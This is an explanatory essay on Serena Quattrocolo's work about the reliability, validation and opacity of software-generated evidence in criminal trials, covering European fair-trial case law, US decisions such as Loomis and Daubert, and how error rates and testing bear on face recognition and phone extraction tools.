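# Serena Quattrocolo on the reliability, validation and opacity of algorithmic evidence in criminal trials

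## Who Serena Quattrocolo is and what she means by evidence produced by software

Serena Quattrocolo is an Italian professor of criminal procedure, the law governing how the state investigates and tries crimes. She studies how evidence produced by software affects the fairness of a trial. Lawyers can cross-examine a witness about what she saw and how well she saw it, but with a program they may have only the result, and perhaps nobody in the courtroom who can explain how the program reached it. Quattrocolo asks whether the parties and the judge can still test such a result, and what a court should do if they cannot.

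Quattrocolo took her law degree at Turin in 1999 and a doctorate in criminal procedure at Genoa in 2003, then rose from research fellow to full professor at Turin. According to her CV at the University of Piemonte Orientale, which runs to mid-2023, she has held a chair there since October 2016. She was also teaching a course at Turin, and that university's research repository lists her work too. In 2021 the Italian justice minister, Marta Cartabia, appointed her to the expert commission for the reform of criminal justice. She was also one of the Italian rapporteurs on AI and criminal justice for the International Association of Penal Law, a society of criminal lawyers that devoted its 2024 congress in Paris to the subject. She wrote her contribution, *AI and the Administration of Criminal Justice in Italy*, with Mitja Gialuz of the University of Genoa.

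Her publications on evidence begin in 2018 with an article on "automated evidence" under the European Convention on Human Rights and a handbook chapter written with Ugo Pagallo. She published two more articles in 2019. In 2020 she published the book *Artificial Intelligence, Computational Modelling and Criminal Proceedings* and a paper on technical remedies with three co-authors. She has written several essays on the subject since.

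### A refrigerator in a murder case

Quattrocolo takes her definition from the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who defines algorithms as "encoded procedures for transforming input data into a desired output". This definition includes procedures that don't use software, such as a paper questionnaire with a scoring table. She is mostly concerned with procedures that a computer runs using a computational model, which is a mathematical representation of some process that turns input data into an output. Algorithmic evidence, then, is information that software generated, selected or interpreted and that one side offers as proof in a trial. She also calls it "automated" or "automatically generated" evidence.

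Quattrocolo's (2019) best illustration, in *Equo processo penale e sfide della società algoritmica*, is an imagined "smart" refrigerator in a room where someone has committed a murder. To keep the food in perfect condition, the refrigerator switches on each time the room warms up, which happens when people are in it. Investigators who obtain the data from its software can work out that the room was not empty at a certain hour.

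No witness saw the people in the room. The conclusion that they were there depends on a rise in temperature, a sensor that registers it, a program that reacts and a log that stores the time. Any of these could mislead. Sunshine or a hot oven can also warm a room, a sensor can drift, and an internal clock can be an hour wrong. The manufacturer wrote the software to keep food cold and had no reason to find out how well it detects people. Quattrocolo does not work through these possibilities herself. She uses the example to raise the prior question of whether the other side can dispute the accuracy of such data at all.

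### What the device records, what the police extract, what a model infers

Software can be involved at several stages in producing evidence, and the stage matters. The refrigerator's log and a photograph's metadata, such as the time it was taken, are both data that a device recorded during its ordinary operation.

Gialuz and Quattrocolo write that when Italian police search a suspect's phone, they extract and decode its contents in their own laboratories or appoint a specialist in digital forensics. A person wrote the messages on the phone, but the extraction software determines which of them come to light and in what form. Investigators can also remotely install a "trojan", a hidden program that switches on the microphone, reports the device's location and gives access to its files. Quattrocolo lists manipulation of those files among the things a trojan makes possible, which is a drawback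 in a tool for collecting evidence.

Face recognition and voice comparison both produce inferences. The Italian scientific police acquired a face recognition system called SARI in 2017. In the version that Gialuz and Quattrocolo report to be in use, an officer submits an image and one or more algorithms search a large database for the same face. A second version, for live cameras, would have compared passers-by with a watch-list of hundreds of thousands of people, but the data protection authority gave a negative opinion on it. In voice comparison, an operator picks the recordings, a program isolates certain measurable features of the voice, and a statistical comparison then indicates how compatible the unknown speaker is with the known one. Gialuz and Quattrocolo add that no existing system captures all the characteristics of a voice at once.

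Quattrocolo (2022), in *Giustizia penale e Intelligenza Artificiale*, asks whether a face recognition system identifies a person or only signals points of similarity between two images, whose origin and quality may be uncertain. The answer depends on how the system works. If it only ranks likenesses, somebody has added the conclusion that the image shows the accused.

A single exhibit can also combine all of this. For example, a camera records a street, police software recovers the footage from a damaged drive, and a recognition program proposes a name. A mistake at any stage passes into the next, so a defence lawyer who challenges only the recognition program may miss an earlier mistake.

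Quattrocolo classifies the evidence differently. She and Gialuz reserve the term "digital evidence" for data that investigators obtain by legally prescribed methods of extraction and preservation. These methods, which go back to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, are meant to guarantee that the data are authentic and unaltered. What they call "automatedly generated evidence" comes from devices that were not designed to produce evidence for trials, mostly commercial ones such as home assistants. It tends to reach the courtroom as a document, without any protocol to guarantee its authenticity.

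The distinction is useful, though in practice the two categories overlap. A laboratory can follow the correct procedure when copying the refrigerator's log and prove that the log has not changed since the murder. This shows that the log is authentic, but not that the refrigerator recorded the temperature accurately or that the investigators drew the right conclusions about the people.

When Gialuz and Quattrocolo wrote, Italian law had no specific rules for automatically generated evidence, so such evidence fell under Article 189 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the general provision for kinds of evidence the code does not regulate. Italy has since passed a broader law on AI, Law 132 of 2025. According to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas*, the law limits AI to auxiliary functions and requires human oversight, but Italy still has no single framework for AI in criminal proceedings.

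### Evidence of the past and predictions of the future

A criminal trial starts from a harmful event and tries to reconstruct what caused it and who was responsible. The refrigerator log can help with this because it bears on whether people were in the room that night. A risk score instead estimates how likely someone is to commit another offence or to abscond before trial. Quattrocolo treats reconstructing past events and predicting future behaviour as separate tasks, and her 2020 book gives each its own part.

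The separation is easy to miss because some of her most prominent court examples concern risk scores. In *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016, the defendant had already pleaded guilty. The dispute was over COMPAS, a commercial program that combined his interview answers with his criminal record and compared them with statistics about a sample population. The trial court had used its score in imposing six years in prison and five of extended supervision. The second case, from a juvenile court in the District of Columbia in 2018, involved SAVRY, a non-digital method that trained professionals use to assess the risk of violence in young people. The judge refused to accept the resulting assessment.

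These cases show how judges respond when a defendant objects that a method is secret or scientifically weak, and similar objections arise over a face match. They carry much less weight as authority on proof of guilt. Later events do not show whether a single risk score was accurate, though they might settle a claim about the past. If the program rates a man "high risk" and he never offends again, the score may still be accurate, because it described how often people like him reoffend. Italian law also separates risk assessment from proof of guilt. It bars expert reports on a defendant's character and criminal tendencies from the trial on guilt, so, as Gialuz and Quattrocolo read it, digital risk assessment could be admitted only after a final conviction.

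Quattrocolo also distinguishes predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where and when crimes are likely, from criminal proceedings. Proceedings start only once someone has allegedly committed an offence, and police plan patrols before that.

### The terms of the debate

In 2022 Quattrocolo complained that criminal lawyers and computer scientists lacked even a common glossary. Eight terms recur in her argument, four from computing and statistics and four from law.

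Source code is the set of human-readable instructions from which programmers build a program. Someone who knows how to read it can see which operations the program carries out on its input. Companies often keep it as a trade secret.

Older programs apply "if this, then that" rules that experts wrote one by one. A machine-learning system instead forms its own rules from a large number of examples, called the training data. In *An introduction to AI and criminal justice in Europe*, Quattrocolo (2019) observes that people still make choices in systems that learn from legal texts, but they select the examples instead of writing the rules.

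A program is opaque when nobody can check afterwards how it got from its input to its output. The code may be secret, it may be open but too technical for anyone except a specialist, or the system may have learned in ways that its makers cannot reconstruct.

An error rate is how often a method gives the wrong answer in tests where the right one is known. A small rate can still produce many mistakes. If a program wrongly matches two faces once in every 10,000 comparisons, comparing one photograph with those of 200,000 people would produce about twenty false matches.

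Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated it. The article does not set detailed rules of evidence. National law determines what evidence a court may admit, while the Strasbourg court considers whether the proceedings as a whole were fair.

The Strasbourg judges developed the principle of equality of arms in their decisions on Article 6, whose text does not mention it. It means that each party must be able to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to the other. The prosecution and defence never have identical powers in a criminal case, and the principle does not require them to. Quattrocolo bases her main objection to untestable software on this principle.

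Under the free evaluation of evidence, the judge decides how much weight to give each item and explains why. The older system of legal proof fixes that weight beforehand by law, for instance by making two witnesses sufficient for a conviction.

The Daubert test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision. Before admitting scientific evidence, a judge considers factors such as whether anyone has tested the underlying theory, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and what its error rate is. The decision binds only American courts, but Quattrocolo notes that most of the highest courts in Europe have used it as a reference.

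### Neither a ban nor a benchmark

In *An introduction to AI and criminal justice in Europe*, Quattrocolo wrote that scholars should not start from the prejudice that computational tools conflict with fundamental rights. Three years later she went further, arguing that no area of criminal justice is off limits to the digital revolution and that the debate must be "neutral and objective" even where a person's liberty is at stake.

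Her reason is partly practical. In a preface to a volume edited by Di Paolo and Pressacco (2022), *Intelligenza artificiale e processo penale*, she describes Italian criminal justice as close to a denial of justice because judges, lawyers and court staff work in such hard conditions. Ruling out in advance a technology that might help would be a strange response. It would also come late, because police in many European countries have already begun to use hacking tools in place of traditional wiretaps and searches, with almost no specific rules.

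She is just as unwilling to let performance decide the matter. Developers rate their products by how seldom they fail, but "technical and scientific efficiency is a parameter that does not belong to justice". Words such as "reliability" and "accuracy" have their own meaning in a criminal court, and many of the tools now in use were built for other purposes. She notes that Article 6 does not expressly mention efficiency, although it does require a hearing within a reasonable time and so is concerned with speed. Her point still holds, because a program that is right 99 times in 100 may leave the hundredth defendant unable to show that it was wrong in his case.

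So she asks whether each use is compatible with existing guarantees such as the presumption of innocence, equality of arms and respect for private life. This is difficult because someone has to examine each tool separately, and she says most criminal lawyers do not yet know enough about computational models to do it well. Her neutral starting point can still lead to strict conclusions. Her report with Gialuz concludes that a court should leave an automated result out of its decision on guilt if no one can validate it afterwards.

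## Why the defence may be unable to challenge the output

Quattrocolo's main objection to untestable software, which she set out in 2019, is that it can make a trial unfair. A trial is fair only if each side has a real chance to contest the accuracy of the other side's evidence. If nobody can refute a program's result without its source code, and the defence cannot obtain the code, the defence cannot show that the result is wrong, even when it is. The prosecution can still use the result without having to explain it. This puts the two sides on an unequal footing, and a court that convicts on such evidence may violate Article 6.

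She presents the step about source code as a working assumption, but taken literally it is too strong. A man whom face recognition places at a robbery can still prove that he was in hospital that day, and an expert can sometimes test a program without seeing its code. However, an alibi contradicts the program's conclusion without showing what went wrong inside the program, and many innocent people have no alibi because they were at home alone.

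The prosecution and defence have had unequal knowledge for as long as courts have heard experts. Quattrocolo mentions the first DNA profiles, and brain scans that bear on whether a defendant was responsible for his acts, where the prosecution usually had the better science. In a passage that the legal database Lexpera reproduces, she and her colleagues explain why technology widens the gap. Public money pays for the prosecution's newest tools, which the defence can seldom afford, and an automated method looks neutral, which discourages anyone from challenging it. She calls algorithmic evidence the most extreme form of the imbalance because even money may not help the defence. A defendant who could pay a geneticist could have an ordinary DNA comparison repeated, but an equally good computer scientist may have nothing to examine.

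Much of the debate treated police software as a threat to privacy, which Article 8 of the Convention protects. *The Impact of AI on Criminal Law, and Its Twofold Procedures* (2018), Quattrocolo's chapter with Ugo Pagallo, treats access to automatically generated data as a question of equality of arms as well. In *Technical Solutions for Legal Challenges* (2020), Quattrocolo, Anglano and colleagues argued openly for moving attention from privacy to equality of arms.

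Treating the problem as one of fair trial rather than privacy matters most when the police have done everything correctly. Suppose a judge authorises a trojan and the officers stay within the warrant. The suspect's privacy complaint fails, but his lawyers may still have no way to check whether the software copied his files accurately. For Quattrocolo, that inability may already be the start of an Article 6 violation, whether or not his right to privacy was violated.

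Conversely, a breach of privacy does not necessarily make a trial unfair. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide *Administration of (unlawfully obtained) evidence* (2023), the Court does not exclude evidence in principle just because the authorities obtained it unlawfully. Quattrocolo cites *Svetina v. Slovenia*, a 2018 case that began with unauthorised access to a victim's phone. The Court observed that the conviction rested on other evidence, which the authorities had collected validly.

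### What the Strasbourg court requires

One of the two older decisions Quattrocolo builds on is *Brandstetter v. Austria* (1991), in which the Court required that each party actually know what the other side has alleged and argued, and have a concrete opportunity to contest it, not an "indirect and purely hypothetical" one. For software, this means a formal right to object is of little use if the defence has no information to base an objection on.

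In *Bykov v. Russia*, the Court asks whether the defendant could challenge the authenticity of the evidence and oppose its use. It also considers the quality of the evidence, including whether the circumstances in which the authorities obtained it cast doubt on its reliability or accuracy. Both questions matter here because a record can be authentic and still inaccurate, as with the refrigerator log.

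Neither case concerned algorithmic output, so Quattrocolo is extending them to cover it. Palmiotto relies on a different part of Article 6, the right to confrontation in paragraph 3(d), under which defendants must be able to challenge the credibility of the evidence against them. That right developed around witnesses, and a program cannot answer questions, so someone has to work out what confronting it would involve.

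The Court came closer to her problem in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland*, in 2019. The prosecution had collected a huge amount of data and searched it with a program called Clearwell. The defendants complained that they could not see the whole collection or run their own searches. As Cardamone recounts in *L'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale e la protezione di diritti fondamentali*, the judges accepted that a prosecutor may sift a mass of material to reduce the file to a manageable size, but said the defence should have a chance to help define the criteria for relevance. They still found the trial fair in this respect. Judge Pavli dissented, saying that the Court had missed a chance to address the combination of new technology and mass evidence. Bartoli asks how much material the defence must receive, how early and in what format, when investigators have taken millions of documents.

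### The ByLock case

The best test of Quattrocolo's argument so far is the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Yalçınkaya taught at a state school in Kayseri. After the attempted coup of July 2016, the police identified him as a user of ByLock, an encrypted messaging application. The Turkish courts held that ByLock was meant only for members of the organisation that the government blamed for the coup. Yalçınkaya said he had never heard of ByLock. A police report of September 2016 on 147 dismissed teachers named him as a user without explaining how he had been identified.

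The data came from ByLock's main server in Lithuania, which the Turkish intelligence agency had accessed early that year. In December the agency gave the raw data to prosecutors in Ankara, and a court there ordered that they be examined and transcribed. Yalçınkaya's conviction for membership of an armed terrorist organisation rested decisively on his use of the application. His defence never received the raw data. According to Cardamone, the Turkish courts did not respond to his request for an independent examination of the data's content and integrity, and gave him no opportunity to see the decrypted ByLock material.

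The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, found a violation of Article 6. It held that withholding the raw data had harmed the defence and that the Turkish courts had done too little to make up for it, but it did not hold that a court must always hand over such data. Because the defence could not test the evidence directly, the courts had to subject its integrity and reliability to the "most searching scrutiny". They gave no reasons for refusing to disclose the data and left the central doubts about it unanswered.

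The judgment supports Quattrocolo on two points. Yalçınkaya also complained about his privacy under Article 8, but the Court found violations only of his rights to a fair trial, to no punishment without law and to freedom of association. A trial can therefore be unfair because the defence could not test digital evidence, even without a finding that the state invaded anyone's privacy. The Court also said that Article 6 should be applied no more strictly or leniently to electronic evidence than to other evidence, which fits her view that the existing guarantees are the right standard.

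The judgment is milder on another point than her argument might suggest, because a refusal to disclose does not by itself make a trial unfair. A national court can compensate for it with careful scrutiny and good reasons. The dispute was also about data, not a program's source code. An expert with the server records might have been able to check whether they were complete and whether they really pointed to Yalçınkaya. The ruling does not settle what a court should do about a model that nobody can explain.

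Even so, the judgment's practical reach is large. The European Court of Human Rights' notice *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023) called the problems systemic and counted about 8,500 similar applications. But few later cases obviously resemble it. The Court's list *Article 6 Criminal* gives one-line summaries of the fifty cases chosen for its case-law guide between October 2023 and early November 2026, and none of the summaries mentions a refusal to provide raw data or a dispute over software output.

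Such a case may be on its way. In March 2026 the campaign group Fair Trials intervened in *Silgir v. Germany (No 2)*, on encrypted messages that police accessed in one country and prosecutors used in another. A later submission, Fair Trials' *Gert Raal Margus Reudolph v. Estonia Joint Written Intervention* (2026), describes messages that Lithuania accessed and Estonia received from the United States. The American documents did not name Lithuania, and the Lithuanian court authorisations did not come with the data. The group argues that this leaves both the trial court and the defence without technical and procedural information. Yalçınkaya's remedy would then be hard to apply, because judges cannot closely scrutinise information they have not received.

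### Secrecy, expertise and learned models

Quattrocolo's term "opacity" covers three different obstacles, and each needs its own remedy.

One reason the defence may be unable to challenge the output is that the code is secret. A company may keep its code as a trade secret so that competitors cannot copy it. The police want secrecy because a covert interception tool works only as long as suspects do not know how it operates. Quattrocolo thinks this is why investigators can hardly ever use open-source software, whose code anyone may read, for covert interception. A court can fairly easily weigh a company's commercial interest against a defendant's liberty, but it is harder to dismiss a police claim that disclosure would ruin a tool for every future investigation.

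Lack of expertise is a separate problem. A lawyer who receives the complete source code may be no better off, because only a computer scientist can draw anything useful from it. Stoykova (2021) found that defendants are in a weak position to challenge digital evidence, and that Europe has no minimum standards to enforce scientific validation in digital forensics. The defence therefore cannot simply ask for proof that the police met such standards. Quattrocolo noted in 2022 that universities were starting courses to give lawyers and computer scientists a common language, but these will not help defendants who are already awaiting trial.

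The last obstacle is machine learning. Unlike a program of hand-written rules, a learned system produces its output largely from numerical settings that it derived from its training data, and the code may show only how it learned. According to Quattrocolo, even quite simple forms of machine learning can make it impossible for the system's own makers to validate a result afterwards. The prosecution's expert may then know as little as the defence's, even though the prosecution is relying on the output to convict.

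### Why disclosure may not be enough

Quattrocolo doubts that transparency is the answer to opacity, although EU data protection law relies heavily on it. She writes that in automated data processing, transparency seems to have become the only test of legitimacy and to have quietly replaced legality. People may be able to see how a tool works even if the law does not permit its use.

She also argues that how much transparency people need depends on what they want to do. Access to the source code, inputs and outputs may satisfy an engineer but give a defendant nothing he can use. This does not justify withholding the code, because information about how a program processes data often depends on access to the code, as Lasagni and Contissa point out.

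Publishing the source code does not solve the problem either. A police force might publish all the code of its face recognition program, and two years later a defendant might ask why the program matched his photograph on a particular night. If the force has since updated the program and nobody kept the old version, the settings or the list of other candidates, no one can reconstruct the result.

Quattrocolo therefore prefers systems designed for "accountability", by which she means that it is possible to account for how a program produced its results from given inputs. She takes the idea from *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 article by Joshua Kroll and other American scholars. In the example, it would require the force to keep the version, the settings and the candidates from the start. But developers must build this in before anyone knows that a trial will take place, and a manufacturer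 of home appliances has little reason to do so.

In *An introduction to AI and criminal justice in Europe*, Quattrocolo distinguishes explaining an output from justifying it. Clear mathematical language is enough to explain an output, because a reviewer can then follow the process from beginning to end. Justifying the output also requires the scientific theory behind the program to be valid. If a program added points to a suspect's score for large feet, a reviewer could follow every step, but no valid theory would support the result.

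### *Loomis* and the secret score

*State v. Loomis*, the dispute over the COMPAS risk score, shows how a court may respond to a complaint about secrecy, although the case concerned sentencing rather than proof of guilt.

According to Quattrocolo, Loomis's lawyers complained that his COMPAS score violated his rights to a sentence based on accurate information and to an individualised sentence, and that the program took his sex into account. The manufacturer protected COMPAS as a trade secret, and the defence argued that this left both the parties and the judge without a sufficient explanation of how the program set its scores and weighed each factor.

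The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's appeal. He knew what information about him had gone into the program and what risk scores had come out. He could compare the two using the user manual and dispute their reliability, so the court found that he had received due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure.

That answer is only partly convincing. Loomis could have spotted it if the program had counted an arrest that never happened, but he could not have found out whether it gave arrests too much weight, because that depended on the part of the program he was not allowed to see. A Strasbourg judge might well ask whether his opportunity to challenge the output was more than "purely hypothetical".

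Quattrocolo argues that the defence conflated two objections and that the court apparently did not notice. One concerned the secrecy of a digital tool. The other concerned whether the psychological and criminological theory behind the score was sound, a question that would also arise if a clerk had calculated the score by hand. Publishing the code would address the first objection but not the second.

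She also thinks that press coverage of a sentence "set by a machine" missed an important part of the decision. The court required every report that presents such a score to a sentencing judge to carry five warnings:

- A trade secret may cover the software.
- The score rests on data about groups and cannot give a highly individualised assessment.
- Nobody has adjusted the tool to the population of the particular state.
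- Its makers designed it for decisions after sentencing.
- Scientists have raised doubts about its reliability.

The warnings tell a judge to be careful. They don't give the defendant anything with which to challenge his own score.

### Is opacity a choice?

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, both at Duke University, argue that a model need not be opaque to be accurate, though many people on both sides of this debate assume it must be. They point to a body of computer science research in which "glass box" models, whose workings people can fully understand, match or beat black boxes. They expect black boxes to do worse in criminal justice, where the data are full of errors. If a clerk has typed in the wrong criminal record, a judge can notice the mistake in a model she understands, but it stays hidden in a black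 box.

They conclude that the government should have to justify any use of a model that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot understand. If they are right, developers could often have avoided creating learned models that nobody can explain, and a prosecutor can no longer present this obstacle as unavoidable.

A company can keep a simple, interpretable model secret as easily as a complicated one, which is why Garrett and Rudin ask for a legal right as well as better engineering. The defence would need less expertise to examine an interpretable model, but someone would still have to judge whether its formula makes sense. Garrett and Rudin's argument is also easier to apply to a risk score, which combines a limited number of facts about a person, than to a face recognition system, which works from the pixels of two photographs.

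### Access for the defence expert

American courts have disagreed about how much the defence may see, and several of the rulings that Garrett and Rudin collect concern software for interpreting mixtures of DNA. In 2012 a Pennsylvania appeals court refused to let independent scientists review one such program, reasoning that nobody could market it if it were available for free. In 2022 New York's highest court accepted a program partly because of studies in which its developer had taken part, and it expected the defence to show a "particularized" need for access. That requirement can be hard to meet, because a lawyer may not be able to say what is wrong with code she has never seen. A New Jersey appeals court, by contrast, ordered disclosure of the source code of a program called TrueAllele in 2021.

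There is good evidence that access to a program's code can matter. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its own DNA program. Concerns about the program's accuracy then emerged, and it went out of use. In 2019 a New York trial judge found that relying on it had been an error, and cited estimates that it could be wrong more than half the time with DNA from four or more people.

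A court can give access to the code without publishing it by issuing a protective order, which lets named people inspect confidential material but forbids them to copy it or use it outside the case. This addresses most of a company's fear of competitors, but it suits police secrets less well, particularly if the expert may not tell the defendant what she found. Two other compromises are the suggestion in *Einarsson* that the defence help set the search criteria and the independent examination that Yalçınkaya asked for.

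Any of these remedies requires an expert with enough time, and money to pay her. Besides the code, she needs the version that the police ran, the input, the settings and, for a learned system, information about the training data. Quattrocolo and colleagues see technical methods as part of the answer, such as ways of assessing whether the evidence from a mobile phone is complete and correct. An expert may be able to find the line that caused a mistake in a program of written rules, but she may read everything the company has on a learned face recognition model and still be unable to explain why it matched the defendant.

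## What it takes to validate an algorithmic tool

Validating a tool means showing by testing that it does what its makers claim, and how often it is wrong. Quattrocolo divides the task into three "layers": the scientific theory behind the tool, the translation of that theory into an algorithm, and the computer's execution of the algorithm. She warns that lawyers who confuse these layers will find it harder to solve the problems such tools create.

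### Theory, encoding and automation

To connect a harmful event with its cause, a criminal court needs a general rule, ideally that B always follows A. Quattrocolo doubts that modern science still offers laws of that kind, and in practice courts rely on theories that leave some room for doubt. At a minimum, she requires that other scientists in the field regard the theory as validated. Good software can't make a tool valid if the theory behind it is wrong. For example, a program meant to detect liars by the shape of their skulls would be worthless even if it measured every skull perfectly.

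Someone then has to encode the theory, which means deciding which facts go in, how much each counts and what comes out. A person could carry out the resulting procedure with pencil and paper. Quattrocolo calls for a "reverse control" on the coding, because a trial is fair only if people can review and challenge the algorithm's results. A mistake at this stage can be as ordinary as a programmer entering ages in months where the formula expects years.

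A dispute over public benefits shows the difference between a bad theory and bad encoding. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), a report on a workshop of American lawyers and technical experts, describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care to patients on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The framework behind it failed to identify cerebral palsy and diabetes, so even perfect code would have given those patients the wrong amount of care. The software also contained several coding errors.

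A person can apply a formula to a few cases in an afternoon, while a computer can apply it to an enormous number in seconds. Quattrocolo thinks that lawyers who fear "the machine" are often objecting to the algorithm, which might restrict a judge's discretion just as much if a clerk applied it by hand. But automation also means that people stop following the steps, and a program will keep producing an absurd answer that a clerk might have noticed. According to the AI Now Institute, DNA software has become so complex that most laboratory technicians cannot reproduce its results without it.

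This scheme suits hand-written programs better than machine learning. The developers of a face recognition system don't encode a theory of what makes two photographs show the same person, so a reviewer has no theory to compare the learned formula with, and it is unclear what a "reverse control" would consist of. Quattrocolo notes the difference between the two kinds of program but does not adapt her layers to it.

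She distinguishes explaining an output from justifying it, citing the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. This distinction follows from the layers, since explaining an output depends on the encoding, while justifying it depends on the theory as well. She adds that if nobody can check an opaque program afterwards, nobody can explain its results or, "consequently", justify them. This last step is open to dispute, because an engineer might reply that a long record of correct answers is a good reason to rely on a program even if nobody can trace its workings.

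### A questionnaire without any software

The District of Columbia decision on SAVRY, a method for assessing the risk of violence in young people, shows that a tool can fail because of its theory alone. SAVRY was not computerised, so the case involved no source code or secret software of the kind at issue in *Loomis*. As Quattrocolo recounts, the defence asked the judge to exclude the assessment, the social services report that drew on it and any related testimony. On 15 May 2018 the court granted the request in part, barring the use of the general assessment of violence risk prepared by the Child Guidance Clinic.

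The AI Now Institute describes what is almost certainly the same case, although it does not name the tool. The District's juvenile system had used the assessment since 2004, and nobody challenged it until 2018. The defence lawyers obtained the questions and the method of administering them, then looked for research showing the method worked. They found two studies, neither of which showed that the assessment was valid. One was twenty years old, and the other was an unpublished master's thesis that nobody had reviewed.

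These two studies can't have been the whole literature on SAVRY, because Quattrocolo cites a 2011 article on how well it predicts. So the ruling is better read as a finding that nobody had proved the method valid in that courtroom than as proof that it doesn't work. It still illustrates her distinction. The lawyers could read the questions and see how the clinic used them, but the assessment failed anyway because the evidence for the theory was too thin.

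Her article gives the legal basis as "rule 720" of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a misprint for Rule 702, which covers expert testimony. It also names the court as the District's "Corte Suprema", probably a mistranslation. The court was most likely the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, whose judges approve the rules for juvenile proceedings, as its *Rule Promulgation Order 08-01* shows.

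### Putting the Daubert criteria to software

Under the Daubert test, courts consider whether standards and controls govern a method's use, along with its testing, peer review, error rate and general acceptance. A court order in *US v. Stevenson* (2023), a case about firearms evidence, sets out these factors.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the US Supreme Court extended the *Daubert* test to technical evidence, so an American judge can apply it to software as well as to the science behind it. Quattrocolo would use the test more narrowly, to exclude algorithms whose underlying theory is unconvincing, and would rely on fair-trial guarantees to address opacity.

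The criteria could do more than that, because the answers may differ between the theory and the software. Biologists may have published and accepted a method for interpreting mixed DNA even though nobody outside the company has read the program that applies it. Participants in the AI Now workshop said DNA laboratories often have to pass tests of their biology and chemistry while their software goes untested, especially for bugs. They also asked whose acceptance should count, and wanted to include computer scientists and software engineers as well as molecular biologists.

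Standards and controls matter most when a computer does the work. A laboratory needs to settle which version its staff may run, who may change the settings and how poor an image they may submit. The error rate covers all the layers together, so naming the wrong person counts as an error whether the cause was a bad theory or a typing mistake. A high rate is a reason to distrust the tool, but the rate alone doesn't identify what to repair.

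The criteria set no threshold for passing, and judges who apply them can reach different results. The *Stevenson* order notes that courts across the country have admitted testimony matching bullets and cartridge cases to guns. But in *United States vs. Marquette Tibbs*, a District of Columbia case, the judge found that this field had neither a sufficiently established error rate nor an objective standard, and let the examiner say only that the gun "cannot be excluded as the source" of the cartridge case. A court could similarly let a face recognition expert say that the program did not rule out the defendant, but not that it identified him.

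Quattrocolo does not set a numerical threshold in either of her 2019 articles. This leaves judges with little guidance, but any single figure would be hard to defend, because the same error rate can mean very different things in different searches.

### Ten false matches in a million

Take some invented figures. A program wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, and the police use it to compare a picture of a robber with a database of one million faces. The expected number of false matches is the number of comparisons multiplied by the error rate:

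1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If the robber is in the database and the program finds him too, the police have about eleven candidates, and one picked at random has about a 9% chance of being the robber. If he is not in the database, all the candidates are innocent, but the list will look much the same.

A prosecutor could truthfully tell the court that the program makes a false match only once in 100,000 comparisons. A judge might take this to mean that the defendant has only a one in 100,000 chance of being innocent. On the match alone, the chance that a randomly chosen candidate is innocent is at least ten in eleven. The judge needs to know what share of the people the program matches are innocent, but the error rate measures only how often it matches an innocent person.

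How much a match proves depends on the size of the search. Among 1,000 people, the same program would produce a false match in only about one search in a hundred. If the police had already found the stolen goods in one man's flat and compared only his photograph, a match would be strong evidence against him. So the judge needs to know how many faces the program searched, how many candidates it returned and what other evidence connects the defendant with the robbery.

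Real systems often rank their candidates by similarity, and the first may well be more likely to be the right person than one picked at random. But a search of a million faces is also likely to find an innocent man who looks very like the robber. Someone would have to test how often the first candidate is the right person, and it is particularly important that the tests include searches where the person in the picture is not in the database.

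Other evidence helps only if it is independent of the search. If a witness picked out the defendant before the police ran the program, the two results support each other. If an officer looks at the program's first candidate and agrees that the man resembles the robber, that adds much less, because the program selected him for that resemblance.

### Testing without the code

The main objection to Quattrocolo's 2019 premise about source code is that anyone with a working copy of a program can test it on cases where the answer is already known. For example, a tester can run a face recognition program on photographs of people she knows and count its mistakes without reading the code.

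Her 2020 paper, *Technical Solutions for Legal Challenges*, written with Cosimo Anglano, Massimo Canonico and Marco Guazzone, also suggests that validation takes more than examining the source code. Quattrocolo and colleagues argue that the main legal problems raised by AI need mainly technical solutions, and that no legal theory which ignores computing expertise "will survive the present time". Their example is checking that phone evidence is complete and correct. An extraction is incomplete if it leaves out half of a conversation, and incorrect if it includes every message but gives the wrong time for one of them.

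Her three co-authors had already worked on a method of this kind. In *Forensic analysis of Telegram Messenger on Android smartphones*, Anglano, Canonico and Guazzone (2017) set out how to analyse the traces that the Telegram messaging application leaves on a phone. They designed experiments to make the application generate and store these traces, and used virtualised smartphones, which are phones simulated on a computer.

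In such an experiment the researcher acts as the user, so she knows what was done and can compare it with the traces that remain. If a police extraction tool misses a kind of trace that the experiments produced, its results are incomplete. A defence expert could repeat the comparison without the tool's source code, but she would need access to the tool itself.

This is a substantial answer to Quattrocolo's 2019 premise, but one limit of tests is the number of cases. A program with a true error rate of one in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 comparisons without a mistake, so a clean result on 3,000 cases rules out that rate with only about 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 300,000 comparisons without an error.

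The test material also has to resemble the evidence. A program that does well on passport photographs may do badly on a dark picture from a camera above a shop door. If most of the faces in the test are of young white men, the overall rate may be a poor guide to how the program performs on an elderly black woman.

Even a perfectly measured error rate does not show whether the result against a particular defendant is wrong. Suppose an extraction tool gives the wrong time only for messages sent in the hour when the clocks go back. A test on thousands of ordinary messages would probably miss the fault, and a defendant whose alibi depended on that hour could be convicted on a wrong timestamp. An expert who read the code might find the fault quickly, and could then show that it affected the defendant's messages.

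The Arkansas case supports both methods. The lawyers discovered the algorithm's faults only during the litigation, after a careful examination of the code and its documentation. But experts at the workshop thought officials could have reduced some of the harm in the benefits cases sooner by testing the systems' outputs at the start.

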